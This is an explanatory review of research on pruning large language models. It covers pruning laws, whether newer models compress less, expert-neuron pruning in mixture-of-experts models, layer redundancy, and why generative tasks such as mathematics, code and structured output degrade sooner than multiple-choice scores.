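*Pruning Laws for Large Language Models* (Sengupta, Chaudhary and Chakraborty, 2025) pruned ten models with 1.3 to 30 billion parameters by 10% to 90%, removing single weights, channels or layers. Every model's performance collapsed by the time 70% to 80% had been removed. Larger models such as LLaMA-13B and OPT-30B held up until 30% to 40%, while the performance of LLaMA-3.2-3B and Phi-3-mini, two small and efficient models, dropped sharply before 20%.

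They fitted a formula in which the score after pruning is the original score × P × (1 − r)^α, where r is the fraction removed and P and α depend on the task. At 50% pruning, it predicts that models keep 82% of their score on reasoning tests and 27% on question answering. The reasoning figure is inflated because all five reasoning tests are multiple-choice, with two to five options per question, and guessing gives about 35% on average. LLaMA-7B scores 64% before pruning, so a model that only guessed would still keep more than half of its score.

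Some studies find that newer models can be compressed less. *GPTailor* (2025) found Llama 3 8B harder to compress than Llama 2, and attributes this to the sevenfold increase in training data, which would leave less redundancy between layers. *Choose Your Model Size* (2025) found the same for Qwen2.5-14B compared with the older LLaMA-13B, and suggests that more training data packs more information into each weight.

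By contrast, when Jamshidi and Shvets removed half the weights of every layer with Wanda, perplexity rose by a factor of 2.4 for LLaMA-2-7B, 1.9 for LLaMA-3-8B and 1.3 for Mistral-7B. The two newer models degraded less, although each of their figures comes from a single run.

The most recent measurements cover mixture-of-experts models. In *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries*, Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026) removed individual neurons from the experts. Their gradient-free score combines the neuron's activation, the router's weight for its expert and the size of the neuron's outgoing weights. The table gives the average share of the original performance that remained, without retraining, on 13 tests of knowledge and generation.

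| Model | 90% of expert neurons kept | 75% kept | 50% kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen1.5-MoE | 95% | 94% | 88% |
| OLMoE | 96% | 95% | 83% |
| Qwen3-30B | 97% | 93% | 61% |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 101% | 91% | 66% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 99% | 97% | 83% |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 99% | 98% | 84% |

Removing a quarter of the expert neurons lowered performance by 2% to 9%. When half were removed, the losses varied widely between models and did not follow model age. Qwen3 lost far more than its two successors, but the oldest Qwen model lost the least. Removing half the expert neurons reduced memory use by only 36% to 43%, because the other parts of the model remained.

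Zhou and colleagues also tested Fisher pruning, which ranks neurons by squared gradients. At 50% pruning, it did worse than their own method on all six models. On Qwen3.6, for example, their method lowered the average score from 84.1 to 75.2, while Fisher pruning lowered it to 51.7 or 58.3, depending on the data used to score the neurons.

This is weak evidence against squared gradients, because the Fisher scores were computed on a single dataset of either mathematics or code, while Zhou and colleagues computed their own score on eleven kinds of text. The choice of text can matter a lot. When they scored Qwen3 on five kinds of generation task instead of all eleven, its result on one programming test rose from 4.0 to 66.8 with the same score and sparsity. The comparison with Fisher scores also has no random baseline.

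*Rethinking Layer Redundancy* (2026) finds that which layers look redundant also depends on the text and the objective used to select them. Removing seven layers from LLaMA-3.1-8B lowered average accuracy from 75.9% to between 57.7% and 62.5%, depending on the search method. The simplest method, which ranks the layers once, did best.

*What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?* (2025) reports that models under-use their depth, whatever their size, training or task. The losses on LLaMA-3.1-8B suggest that a layer that changes the signal only slightly may still be necessary. GradPruner removed 13 layers from the same model with far smaller losses, but it also fine-tuned the model on each task and merged some of the removed layers into the remaining ones.

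### What degrades first

Multiple-choice tests miss much of the damage from pruning, because the model only has to rank a few given answers. Shrestha, Shrestha and colleagues (2026), in *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning*, removed 25% of the layers from several models, then fine-tuned each pruned model on answers the intact model had written. The pruned models mostly kept 80% or more of their original performance on classification tests, but most kept less than 65% on tests that required them to write out mathematics or code.

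Shrestha and colleagues fine-tuned all the remaining weights on school mathematics problems, but this did not close the gap on similar test problems.

| Model | Intact | Pruned, before fine-tuning | Pruned, best after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 89.4% | 2.1% | 65.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 79.3% | 0.9% | 51.5% |
| Mistral-7B | 46.1% | – | 11.3% |

Removing a single layer could damage specific abilities. To separate arithmetic from the ability to write a long solution, Shrestha and colleagues gave Llama 200 short sums and checked only the first token of the answer. Accuracy fell substantially when they removed a layer near the middle. Removing layer 23 from Qwen sharply increased unbalanced parentheses in code. Summaries of news articles stayed largely intact.

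Expert pruning also does the most harm where the output has to be exact. *REAP the Experts* (2025) reports that removing 25% of a model's experts lowered coding accuracy by only 0.16% on average, and removing 50% lowered it by only 1.2%. *Prune, Don't Merge* (2026) tested the same method on multilingual production tasks. For Qwen3-30B, removing 25% of the experts did almost no harm outside text generation. Removing 50% lowered the model's score by 22 points on writing domain descriptions and by 25 on filling in email templates. Most of the damage came from broken formatting rules, invalid structured data, untranslated template phrases and text that did not stop, none of which show up in benchmark averages.
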